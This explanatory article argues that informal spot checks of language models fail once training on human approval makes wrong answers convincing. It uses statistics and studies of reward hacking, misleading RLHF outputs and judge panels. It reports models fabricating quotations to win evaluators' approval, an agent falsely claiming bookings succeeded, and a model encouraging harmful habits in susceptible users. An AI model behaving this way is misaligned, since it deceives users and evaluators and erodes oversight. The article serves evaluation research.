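# Why spot checks miss models that mislead their evaluators

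## What a spot check is and when it works

A spot check of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) is an informal reading of a few of its outputs. After a round of training, a developer types in some prompts, reads the responses and judges whether the model has improved. The developer uses no fixed sample, scoring rule or comparison. Many developers call this a "vibe check". It can take minutes, and it has exposed some well-known training failures in models that scored well. It may be a much weaker test of a model that was rewarded in training for winning human approval, because the errors that remain after such training are likely to be the ones that people accept.

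OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a large developer does spot checks. The company wrote it after releasing and then withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Before a launch, internal experts spend significant time with the new model and ask whether its answers feel helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave. These experts are experienced designers who know that document. OpenAI regards their review as a sanity check for problems that its other tests might miss. Those tests include automatic scoring on fixed sets of questions, safety evaluations, and A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company looks at how they rate and use it.

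Other spot checks are less careful. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on top of existing language models. Twelve of them began with vibe checks, and one called such checks "irreplaceable", yet only three could explain at all clearly what they did. A designer of a creative writing assistant kept a large spreadsheet, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and marked each result, but still attributed the final verdict to vibes. Van der Maden and colleagues defend the habit as a necessary adaptation to systems that are hard to predict and whose qualities are hard to measure. Their defence is good when the reader's reaction is the standard, as in judging whether a character sounds like a real person, but weaker for matters of fact. Another participant, who worked on a speech system for hospitals, pointed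 out that one wrong word can negate a whole clinical report.

Most people who test models this way believe they are also checking facts. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical users. About 82% had tested models informally, usually by trying tasks from their own work and comparing two models' answers. When asked what they judged, 92% named correctness and 59% named clarity. The researchers also used vibe-testing to choose the two models that helped them sort their data.

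### How training on human approval works

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of writing to predict what comes next. The resulting "base model" continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a base model that received the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

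Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main methods for turning such a program into an assistant. In the standard recipe, developers first train the base model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns the format. Next they collect human judgements. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and many people do this for many prompts. Since people are too slow and expensive to rate every output during training, the developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which reads an answer and returns a single number predicting how well people would like it. The usual way to fit it assumes that

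P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means that about 88% of choices should go to A. The fitting procedure adjusts r until these predicted chances match the recorded choices as well as possible. Truth enters the formula only so far as it influenced what people chose.

In the last step, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because without one the training can end in nonsense that happens to score well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes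 the same cycle of feedback, reward model and optimisation, and notes that developers often repeat it.

RLHF is now only part of this later training. Lambert also describes a newer method that rewards answers a program can verify, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, so raters' opinions don't affect the score. Human approval still matters for answers a program can't check. OpenAI's list of what it tries to reward includes whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and also whether users like them.

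### Correctness, approval and training score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities in this kind of training that are easy to confuse. Correctness is whether the output is right. Approval is whether a human evaluator, usually short of time, judges it right. The training score is the number that the reward model or another automatic rule assigns to it.

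To measure correctness, researchers need a gold label, which is a verdict from a more reliable method than the review they are testing. For questions about long passages of prose, Wen and colleagues got these labels from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit. For computer programs, they used an average of 34 tests per problem and counted a program as correct only if it passed them all. Such labels are too expensive to produce on a large scale, so a developer reading a few fresh outputs will seldom have them.

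Human approval differs from correctness because hurried people overlook subtle errors and rely on shortcuts. The training score approximates approval, so it inherits these defects and adds its own. In Wen and colleagues' study of programs, human evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with the training score (0.59), which measured only whether a program passed the two easiest tests, than with true correctness (0.49).

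The verdicts below are invented to illustrate a possible outcome. A model answers eight questions before and after a round of RLHF, and the training corrects none of its wrong answers.

| Question | Gold label, before and after | Evaluator, before | Evaluator, after | Training score, before | Training score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | approves | approves | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | right | approves | approves | 7 | 8 |
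| 3 | right | approves | approves | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | right | rejects | approves | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | wrong | approves | approves | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | wrong | rejects | approves | 3 | 8 |
| 7 | wrong | rejects | approves | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | wrong | rejects | rejects | 2 | 9 |
| All | 4 of 8 right | 4 of 8 approved | 7 of 8 approved | mean 4.75 | mean 7.75 |

The approval rate, the share of all outputs that the evaluator judges correct, rises from 50% to 88%, while the share that are actually correct stays at 50%. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator judges correct, rises from 25% to 75%. A developer who judges the new answers the way this evaluator does will think the model has improved a great deal.

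Question 8 is a different kind of failure. The reward model's score for this answer rose more during training than its score for any other, but the evaluator still rejects the answer.

Both kinds are cases of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Lambert traces the problem to Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. His examples from language models include repeating rare words that a reward model overvalues and giving verbose, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats exploiting surface features and gaming evaluators as separate categories.

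### Failures that a glance exposes

Reading a few outputs earned its reputation by catching failures of the kind described in question 8. The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game awards points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal racing benchmark. The program they trained steered into a lagoon and circled there, timing its laps to knock over the same three targets whenever they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score averaged 20 percent above that of human players. Google DeepMind (2020) later described the points for targets as a "shaping reward", which makes learning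 easier by rewarding intermediate steps, and explained that they had changed the best strategy from racing to circling.

Anyone with only the benchmark figures would have ranked this program above a person. Anyone who watched the screen for ten seconds would not.

In the second case, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news articles, as described in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. As a reward they used ROUGE, an automatic score for how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Rewarding ROUGE alone raised the score for single-word overlap from 38.30 to 41.16. On one article about the Bahrain Grand Prix, the new model scored 50.00, against 41.58 for the version with ordinary training, but its summary trailed off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." Paulus and his co-authors also had people rate summaries of 100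 articles without knowing which model had written them. The ROUGE-only model averaged 4.18 out of 10 for readability, against 6.76 for ordinary training. These ratings measured the size of the problem, but reading the Grand Prix summary was enough to see that something was wrong. A mixed objective, which also rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text, raised readability to 7.04 and kept part of the gain in ROUGE.

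In both cases the scoring rule and the human observer missed different things. Counting shared words does not detect whether a sentence is finished, but any reader can tell. The points system did not account for whether the boat was on fire. Training pushed each program into behaviour whose faults did not lower its score but were obvious to the person checking. Wen and colleagues add that such failures do less harm, since people who recognise a bad output can reject it, and that training produces them more easily, because the model receives the automatic score directly, whereas any effect on human evaluators has to carry over from training on that score.

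The border is not sharp. Alongside the boat and the summariser, Wen and colleagues list a model that was rewarded based on upvotes on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and learned to write longer and worse answers. They class this as a failure that does not mislead people, but a long answer that is slightly worse than a short one is much harder to spot than a burning boat.

### When the reader shares the raters' weaknesses

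OpenAI's 2016 article suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. RLHF developed from that idea, and it does remove many crude failures. But it also trains the model on human judgement, so a human spot check loses some of its independence from the training.

Wen and colleagues argue in their discussion section that developers often train too hard on a measure that does not track real progress, and usually find out by looking at a few examples. But if the measure is human approval, training favours examples that people approve of, so developers may approve of them too and miss the problem. Wen and colleagues say this could happen to anyone, including themselves and their readers.

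An invented example shows how this could happen even when the model improves. Suppose a batch of outputs contains 100 wrong answers, 50 blatant and 50 subtle, and a reviewer recognises 90% of the blatant errors and 20% of the subtle ones. A reviewer who read the whole batch would find 55 errors. Suppose training on approval then removes 40 of the blatant errors but none of the subtle ones, because raters had seldom marked answers down for them. The reviewer would now find 19 of the remaining 60 errors. Errors have fallen by 40%, while the errors the reviewer finds have fallen by about two thirds. The detection probability, the chance that a reviewer who reads a bad output recognises it as bad, has dropped from 55% to 32%.

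A model can mislead its evaluators without wanting to deceive them. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing a person pairs of video clips and asking which was closer to the goal, a forerunner of today's RLHF. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of one person's time, were enough to teach a backflip. In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators judged depth badly from a flat picture, so they approved the useless movement and training reinforced it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge distance. "Misleading" here describes the effect on the evaluator, so it also applies to a language model whose wrong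 answers happen to read well.

The argument is weaker where a model can earn its reward by being right, because correct answers win approval too and training may well push the model towards them. Researchers disagree about how far ordinary RLHF pushes in the other direction. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made wrong answers more convincing. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll attribute much of that result to faults in the set-up, though they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

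Developers also differ from the people whose ratings shaped the reward. They may know the subject better, and they may have seen the same tricks in earlier models. A specialist who has an afternoon and the source material open will catch errors that a rater with three minutes misses, but a developer who skims twenty answers before a meeting spends less time on each than the rater did.

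## What a small sample can and cannot show

A developer who reads twenty outputs and finds nothing wrong may still have missed a serious fault. The fault may be so rare that none of the twenty contained it, which is sampling error. Or several may have contained it and the developer mistook them for good answers, which is biased judgement. Reading more outputs reduces sampling error but doesn't correct biased judgement, so it can make a wrong conclusion look better supported.

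### The chance of catching a fault

Suppose a fault occurs in a share p of all outputs (its base rate), and the reviewer's detection probability is d. A randomly chosen output then leads to a catch with probability pd, because it has to be faulty and the reviewer has to notice. With probability 1 − pd it leads to nothing. If the outputs are independent of one another, n of them in a row lead to nothing with probability (1 − pd)^n, so

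P(at least one catch) = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

If a fault occurs in 5% of outputs, a reviewer who reads ten outputs and recognises every faulty one she sees has a 40% chance of catching at least one. If she recognises half of them, the chance is 22%. In both cases, she will most likely find no faults.

| Base rate | Detection probability | 10 outputs | 20 outputs | 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 40% | 64% | 99% |
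| 5% | 0.5 | 22% | 40% | 92% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 2% | 4% | 18% |

For a given sample size, the chance of catching a fault depends only on the product of p, the share of outputs that contain it, and d, the chance that a reviewer recognises it. A 5% fault that reviewers recognise a fifth of the time is as hard to catch as a 1% fault that they always recognise. Careful reading can therefore make up for a small sample. If 5% of outputs contain a fault, reading ten closely enough to recognise it 90% of the time gives about the same chance of catching it as skimming 46 and recognising it 20% of the time.

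Training on approval can lower both p and d. In the invented batch from the previous section, the errors a reviewer would recognise fell from 55 to 19. If that batch held 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who read 20 would have a 68% chance of catching an error before training and a 32% chance afterwards.

### What a clean sample rules out

A developer has usually read n outputs, found no faults, and wants to know how common a fault could still be. Medical researchers have a rule of thumb for this, the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If none of n patients has had a complication, one can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3 in n.

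Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain where the 3 comes from. One looks for the highest risk p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch and his colleagues recommend it for samples above 30, but it is not far off for smaller ones. It gives 15% for twenty cases, where the exact value is 14%, and 30% for ten cases, where the exact value is 26%.

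A developer who recognises every faulty output she reads, and finds none in a sample of twenty, can rule out with 95% confidence only fault rates above 14%. If she recognises only a fraction d of faulty outputs, and the fault rate is p, she catches faults at the rate pd. Her sample then limits pd to 14%, so the limit on p is 14% divided by d. If she recognises half of the faulty outputs, finding no faults in twenty is compatible with a fault rate of 28%.

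In a paper for surgeons, Eypasch and his colleagues examined published series of keyhole appendix and gall bladder removals, none of which reported a patient losing a limb or dying from a major blood vessel injury. The upper limit on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. They called it premature or even irresponsible to declare such an operation the method of choice based on one of these studies.

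People who treat the upper limit as an estimate of the risk, however, can overstate the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) takes up an example from the 1983 paper. A dye that radiologists had used for years caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the new dye's risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. The rate that fits the data best is zero, and neither figure helps much in choosing between the dyes. Winkler and his co-authors prefer to start from what doctors already believed, for example that the new dye was probably about as risky as the old one and almost certainly less than five times as risky. When they combined that belief with the 167 cases without a reaction, the 95% limit fell to 0.11%.

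A developer can reason the same way from the known failure rate of the previous model. This is sensible after a small update but riskier after a round of training that changed what the model gets rewarded for, since the old failure rate may no longer predict the new one. With samples as small as those in a spot check, the result also depends mostly on the starting belief. Winkler and his colleagues tried several standard ways of expressing "no prior knowledge" and found that, after ten clean cases, the 95% limit ranged from nearly zero to 24%.

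Widely used models also have faults too rare to show up reliably in twenty outputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses in ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A reviewer who reads twenty outputs has a 0.7% chance of seeing a case, even if she recognises the fault every time. For a 95% chance, she would need to read about 8,500 outputs, which would take about 140 hours at a minute each. Yet a million responses would contain about 350 cases.

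One sighting may not be enough either, because a single odd answer is easy to dismiss as a fluke. The same OpenAI researchers assumed that their automated audit would be sure to catch a new kind of fault only if it appeared at least ten times. With some 700,000 responses and an allowance for up to ten new kinds of fault, the lowest rate they could count on detecting was about 2.9 per 100,000. Under the rule of three, which requires only one sighting, it would have been 0.4 per 100,000. The researchers treat sample size and auditing as separate problems. Their threshold addresses only sample size and assumes that the audit recognises the fault.

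### When more reading strengthens the wrong conclusion

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are correct both before and after a round of RLHF, and that evaluators approve 80% of the correct ones each time. For the false positive rate, take the values that Wen and colleagues measured on programming problems before and after training, 29.6% and 47.9%. The approval rate is then

before: 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.296 = 0.498

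after: 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.479 = 0.607

As in the earlier eight-question example, approval rises, here from about 50% to 61%, with no gain in correctness.

The error comes from how the evaluators judge answers, so a larger sample doesn't help. If the developer judges twenty of the new answers the way these evaluators do, the approval rate she sees will usually fall between 39% and 82%, a range that barely includes the true figure of 40%. With 200 answers the range narrows to between 54% and 68%, and with 2,000 to between 59% and 63%, so reading more answers makes her more confident in ruling out the true figure. The comparison with the old model has the same problem. With twenty answers from each model, the 11-point gain would be within the range of chance, but with 1,000 from each it would look like solid evidence of progress.

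If she knew how often evaluators go wrong, she could correct for it. Write A for the approval rate, t for the share of correct answers that evaluators approve and f for the false positive rate. Rearranging the sums above gives

share correct = (A − f) / (t − f)

With the new false positive rate, the formula returns the correct figure of 40%. But a developer probably measured her evaluators' error rates some time ago, on an older model's outputs. If she uses the old rate of 29.6%, the formula returns 62%. She will think correctness has risen by 22 points, twice the rise in raw approval, because the formula assumes wrong answers are as easy to spot as they used to be.

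She needs a fresh set of gold labels for the new model's answers, but the set can be small. Fifty answers with reliable verdicts would usually put the share correct between 26% and 54%. That range is wide, but it excludes 61%, whereas 2,000 casual approvals would have made her confident in the wrong number.

### Second reviewers with the same blind spots

Teams often add a second reviewer to make a review safer. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose there are 100 wrong answers and each reviewer recognises 50 of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer will catch about half of the 50 that the first missed, for a total of about 75. If the same 50 answers fool both reviewers, they will find only 50 between them, and their agreement on the rest will look like confirmation that those answers are correct.

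Researchers have measured this overlap in panels of language models that act as judges, which many developers now use in place of human raters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each question, and their majority answer served as the gold label. To express the overlap, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

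effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if φ is 0, and as only one if φ is 1. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so nine judges count as 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that count above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never be unanimously wrong.

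Panels of other sizes behave similarly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed, and that using a different model family, prompt style or training run did not remove the shared errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges amounted to only about two effective votes when they counted errors against a single correct label. When they instead measured how closely the panel's spread of answers matched the spread among human annotators, the same judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people.

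Li and his co-authors improved smaller panels of five and seven judges by replacing at most two members. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate in the pool, and the replacements ranked fifteenth or lower. Yet the panels became more diverse and slightly more accurate, because the strong judges had been duplicating one another.

These measurements are of language models on short questions, and the errors of human colleagues may overlap less or more. If the misses of the two reviewers above were as correlated as the errors of Kohli's judges, the pair would find about 65 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 75, so a second reviewer would still help. But a second reviewer with the same habits may catch very few additional errors of the kind that remain after a model is trained on approval. A weaker reviewer who checks differently, such as by running the program instead of reading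 it, may add more than a second expert reader.

### When a few users carry the risk

The calculations so far treat every output as equally likely to be faulty. This is harmless if the developer draws conversations at random from real use, since p can then stand for the average rate. But in a spot check, developers mostly type their own prompts. If a model misbehaves only with a certain kind of user, and the developer does not seem to be that kind of user, p is zero in her sample and increasing n will not reveal the fault.

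Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such a model in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, an earlier paper with the same first author as the ChatGPT study. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to users played by a second language model, which also rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the first model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

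When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, the model was supposed to book flights, hotels and tickets with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the error message. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about an error, so the model learned to report that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

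In the experiment most relevant to spot checks, Williams and his colleagues used conversations resembling therapy, in which users described problems such as gambling, smoking or violent impulses. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user. Some profiles described people who were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave high ratings when it encouraged the harmful habit. The rest described independent people, who gave high ratings to sound advice. The researchers then gradually reduced the share of gullible users. Even when they were only 2% of the population, the trained model encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could get the highest total rating only by treating the two groups differently.

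Twenty conversations drawn at random from that population would include no susceptible user 67% of the time (0.98^20), and it would take about 150 to have a 95% chance of including one. The researchers also ran two standard benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language, but the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as it had before training. Mixing conventional safety examples into the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

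The user profiles in the simulation made it easy for the model to identify which users would reward it for doing harm. In one follow-up test, the researchers replaced the description of a gullible person with an irrelevant clue, the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to use that instead. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer each user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users, but also in 20% of conversations with the others. Half of the users in these tests were susceptible, so almost half of all conversations in the identical-message variant would have been harmful, and anyone reading twenty of them would have noticed. The evidence that such behaviour can stay hidden therefore comes mainly from the 2% experiment, where the model had a written profile of the user.

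The users were simulated, and Williams and his co-authors concede that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. They aimed to show that targeting can emerge, and they make no claim about how often it does. They also point out that paid raters are harder to exploit this way, because the model usually has no information about them. A product that stores information about its users and trains its model on their ratings is closer to the simulation.

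A small sample is enough if the developer can tell which users are at risk. Twenty conversations with susceptible users show as much about how the model treats them as 1,000 random ones, which would contain about twenty. Knowing which group to look at is harder. A reviewer might well think of testing with a vulnerable user, but not with people who like red. Williams and his colleagues recommend inspecting outputs from the same kinds of conversation that the model was trained on, since these will contain the clues it learned, but only the developer has access to those conversations.

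### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Even in the right kind of conversation, a model may misbehave too rarely for a small test to show it. A conventional test records only whether each answer was acceptable, so a hundred refusals to a hundred dangerous requests count as identical results. But language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour its "elicitation probability". This probability is much higher for some requests than for others, and a developer can measure the difference before any of them has succeeded.

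These chances add up in use. If request i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the probability that at least one of n requests succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

which is the detection formula again, with a different p for each request and nobody needed to notice. If every request had a chance of one in 100,000, half a million of them would produce the behaviour at least once with a probability above 99%.

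In practice much of the risk sits with a few unusually effective requests, and a larger deployment will contain more effective ones than any in the test. To predict how effective, the researchers rank the test requests by elicitation probability and look at the ten highest. They use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. For many kinds of data it implies that the top values grow in a regular way as the sample grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, their method assumes that

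−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

for some constants C and k, which they estimate from the ten highest values. In plain terms, every tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the logarithm by the same factor.

As an invented example, suppose the top request in 100 works one time in a million (10^−6), and the top one in 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests, the top request in 10,000 will work about one time in 460 (10^−2.7), and the top one in 100,000 about one time in 60. A persistent user could then produce in an afternoon a behaviour that a tester with 1,000 requests would probably never have seen.

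To test the method, Jones and his colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using several versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024, they made forecasts from small subsets of the requests and compared them with results from much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to predict the most effective of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The method tended to err towards caution, underestimating the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler one that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

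A factor of ten is a wide margin, and a forecast based on ten data points can change considerably depending on which requests are tested. The largest deployments in the study were at most a thousand times the size of the test, while real ones reach billions of requests. The researchers also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source. They did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, so a developer whose test included none of the susceptible users in the therapy simulation would have had no warning from the method.

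The method also needs a way to tell whether each output shows the behaviour. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a word such as "bleach" in a recipe for chlorine gas. A computer can check millions of outputs for a word, but no single word identifies a wrong answer that reads like a right one. If the judge who scores the test outputs accepts such answers, the forecast will contain the same error at every scale.

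## The experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing

The study by Wen and colleagues, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, is the main experimental evidence that training on approval can make human review less reliable. Other researchers had already deliberately built language models that mislead people, for example by instructing a model to deceive or by training it to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Wen and colleagues tested whether a model would become misleading without anyone intending it. They trained two small models with what they call a standard RLHF pipeline and paid people for about 150 hours of work judging outputs from before and after the training. Approval rose much more than correctness. Another team later found serious faults in the training, which undermine some of the study's conclusions far more than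 others.

### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Wen and colleagues cut each question's four possible answers to two, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes from human readers, so that the wrong answer was always tempting. The model had to pick an answer and write an argument for it. The researchers started by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a small base model from Meta, on 531 examples of answers with arguments.

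They then ran the reinforcement learning twice, with different reward models. One was specific to the task and was trained on human verdicts about 8,525 answers with arguments. The other was general and was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one.

The programming task used Deepseek-Coder-7B and problems from APPS, a collection of hard programming problems. No large collection of human verdicts on such programs existed, so the researchers built a substitute. In a pilot study, people checking a program mostly tried it on simple inputs, running an average of 2.4 tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of a problem's tests, which were those that the starting model's programs passed most often. This rule was quite a good stand-in for a hurried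 human, since it correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as one evaluator's verdicts did with another's (0.63). But the programming reward used no human preferences, so "human feedback" is a loose description of that part of the experiment.

### How people judged the outputs

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and kept 35 after a training phase. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. They dismissed people who agreed with the model blindly, tested programs carelessly or submitted verdicts that ChatGPT appeared to have written, so the remaining evaluators were probably more careful than typical paid raters.

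Evaluators in the reading task had three minutes to decide which of the two answers was correct, with the passage, the question and the model's argument on the screen. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators could search it but not read it through. Evaluators in the programming task had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. In both tasks, evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training, and they never judged the same question twice.

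The evaluators stated how confident they were that the output was correct, on a scale of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval. They paid $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, a verdict given at full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a verdict at 75% earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. An evaluator with even odds of being right would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers chose this scheme to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

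Each comparison covered 250 questions: 100 that both versions of the model got right, 100 that both got wrong, and 50 that only one got right. The researchers weighted the verdicts to reflect the full set of questions. They calculated the false positive rate only from questions that both versions got wrong. Otherwise, the rate might have risen simply because the questions the model still got wrong after training were harder. Each of these rates therefore comes from only about 100 questions.

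### Approval, errors and false positives

The table gives the main results. The error rate is the share of all verdicts that were mistaken, whether the evaluator approved a wrong output or rejected a right one.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval rate | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 71% |
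| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the general reward model, evaluators recognised 53% of wrong answers before training and 30% afterwards. With the task-specific reward model, their verdicts after training were wrong more than half the time.

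A few gullible people could have produced such averages, so Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the two versions of the model. Most evaluators did worse on the trained version. The probability of differences this large arising by chance was 0.003 in each reading comparison and 0.049 in programming, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. The programming result is less certain because there were only ten evaluators, though nine of them did worse.

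Records of the evaluators' work suggest that they tried just as hard with outputs that looked more polished. They used the full three minutes on reading questions for both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, with more varied inputs.

Evaluators also became surer of their mistakes. In the reading task, the training led them to approve more wrong answers with full confidence. In programming, they gave most of the additional approvals at 75% confidence, even though the payment scheme favoured claiming certainty. The researchers suspect that people who know a problem is hard hesitate to declare any program free of bugs.

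In the most informative control, the researchers rewarded true correctness. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. So how much reinforcement learning makes wrong outputs convincing depends on what it rewards. The reading model trained on correctness often left evaluators unsure, because its reward did not encourage good explanations. Approval can therefore rank models badly, since a developer who relied on it would have chosen the reading model that had learned to argue over the one trained on correctness.

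### How wrong answers won approval

Wen and colleagues read the outputs alongside the evaluators' reasons for their verdicts. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. When asked about redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which are free to read, both versions wrongly answered that this could bring publishers more money. The starting model explained in general terms how that might happen. The trained model presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists, dates and sums in the billions, and an evaluator accepted the answer because of the statistics. Most of the figures were about gains to national economies, so they would have been weak evidence that publishers gain even if the quotations had been genuine.

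Another question was about a story in which a doctor examines an alien named Parks and suspects nothing. The correct explanation is that Parks's anatomy is almost identical to a human's. Both the starting model and the trained model instead credited his disguise and made up a remark by the doctor as evidence. The starting model's made-up remark ended in the garbled sentence "You're a human being at all", and the evaluator rejected the answer. In the trained model's answer, the doctor patted Parks on the back and praised his health in fluent English, and the evaluator wrote that the evidence "directly states" how good the disguise was.

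Some of the misleading evidence was real but selective. Asked whether a race called the Belphins were robots or aliens, both versions of the model quoted lines from the story to support the wrong choice. Evaluators found the starting model's quotation irrelevant and the trained model's convincing. Checking that a quotation appears in the passage doesn't catch this, because the lines that matter were left out.

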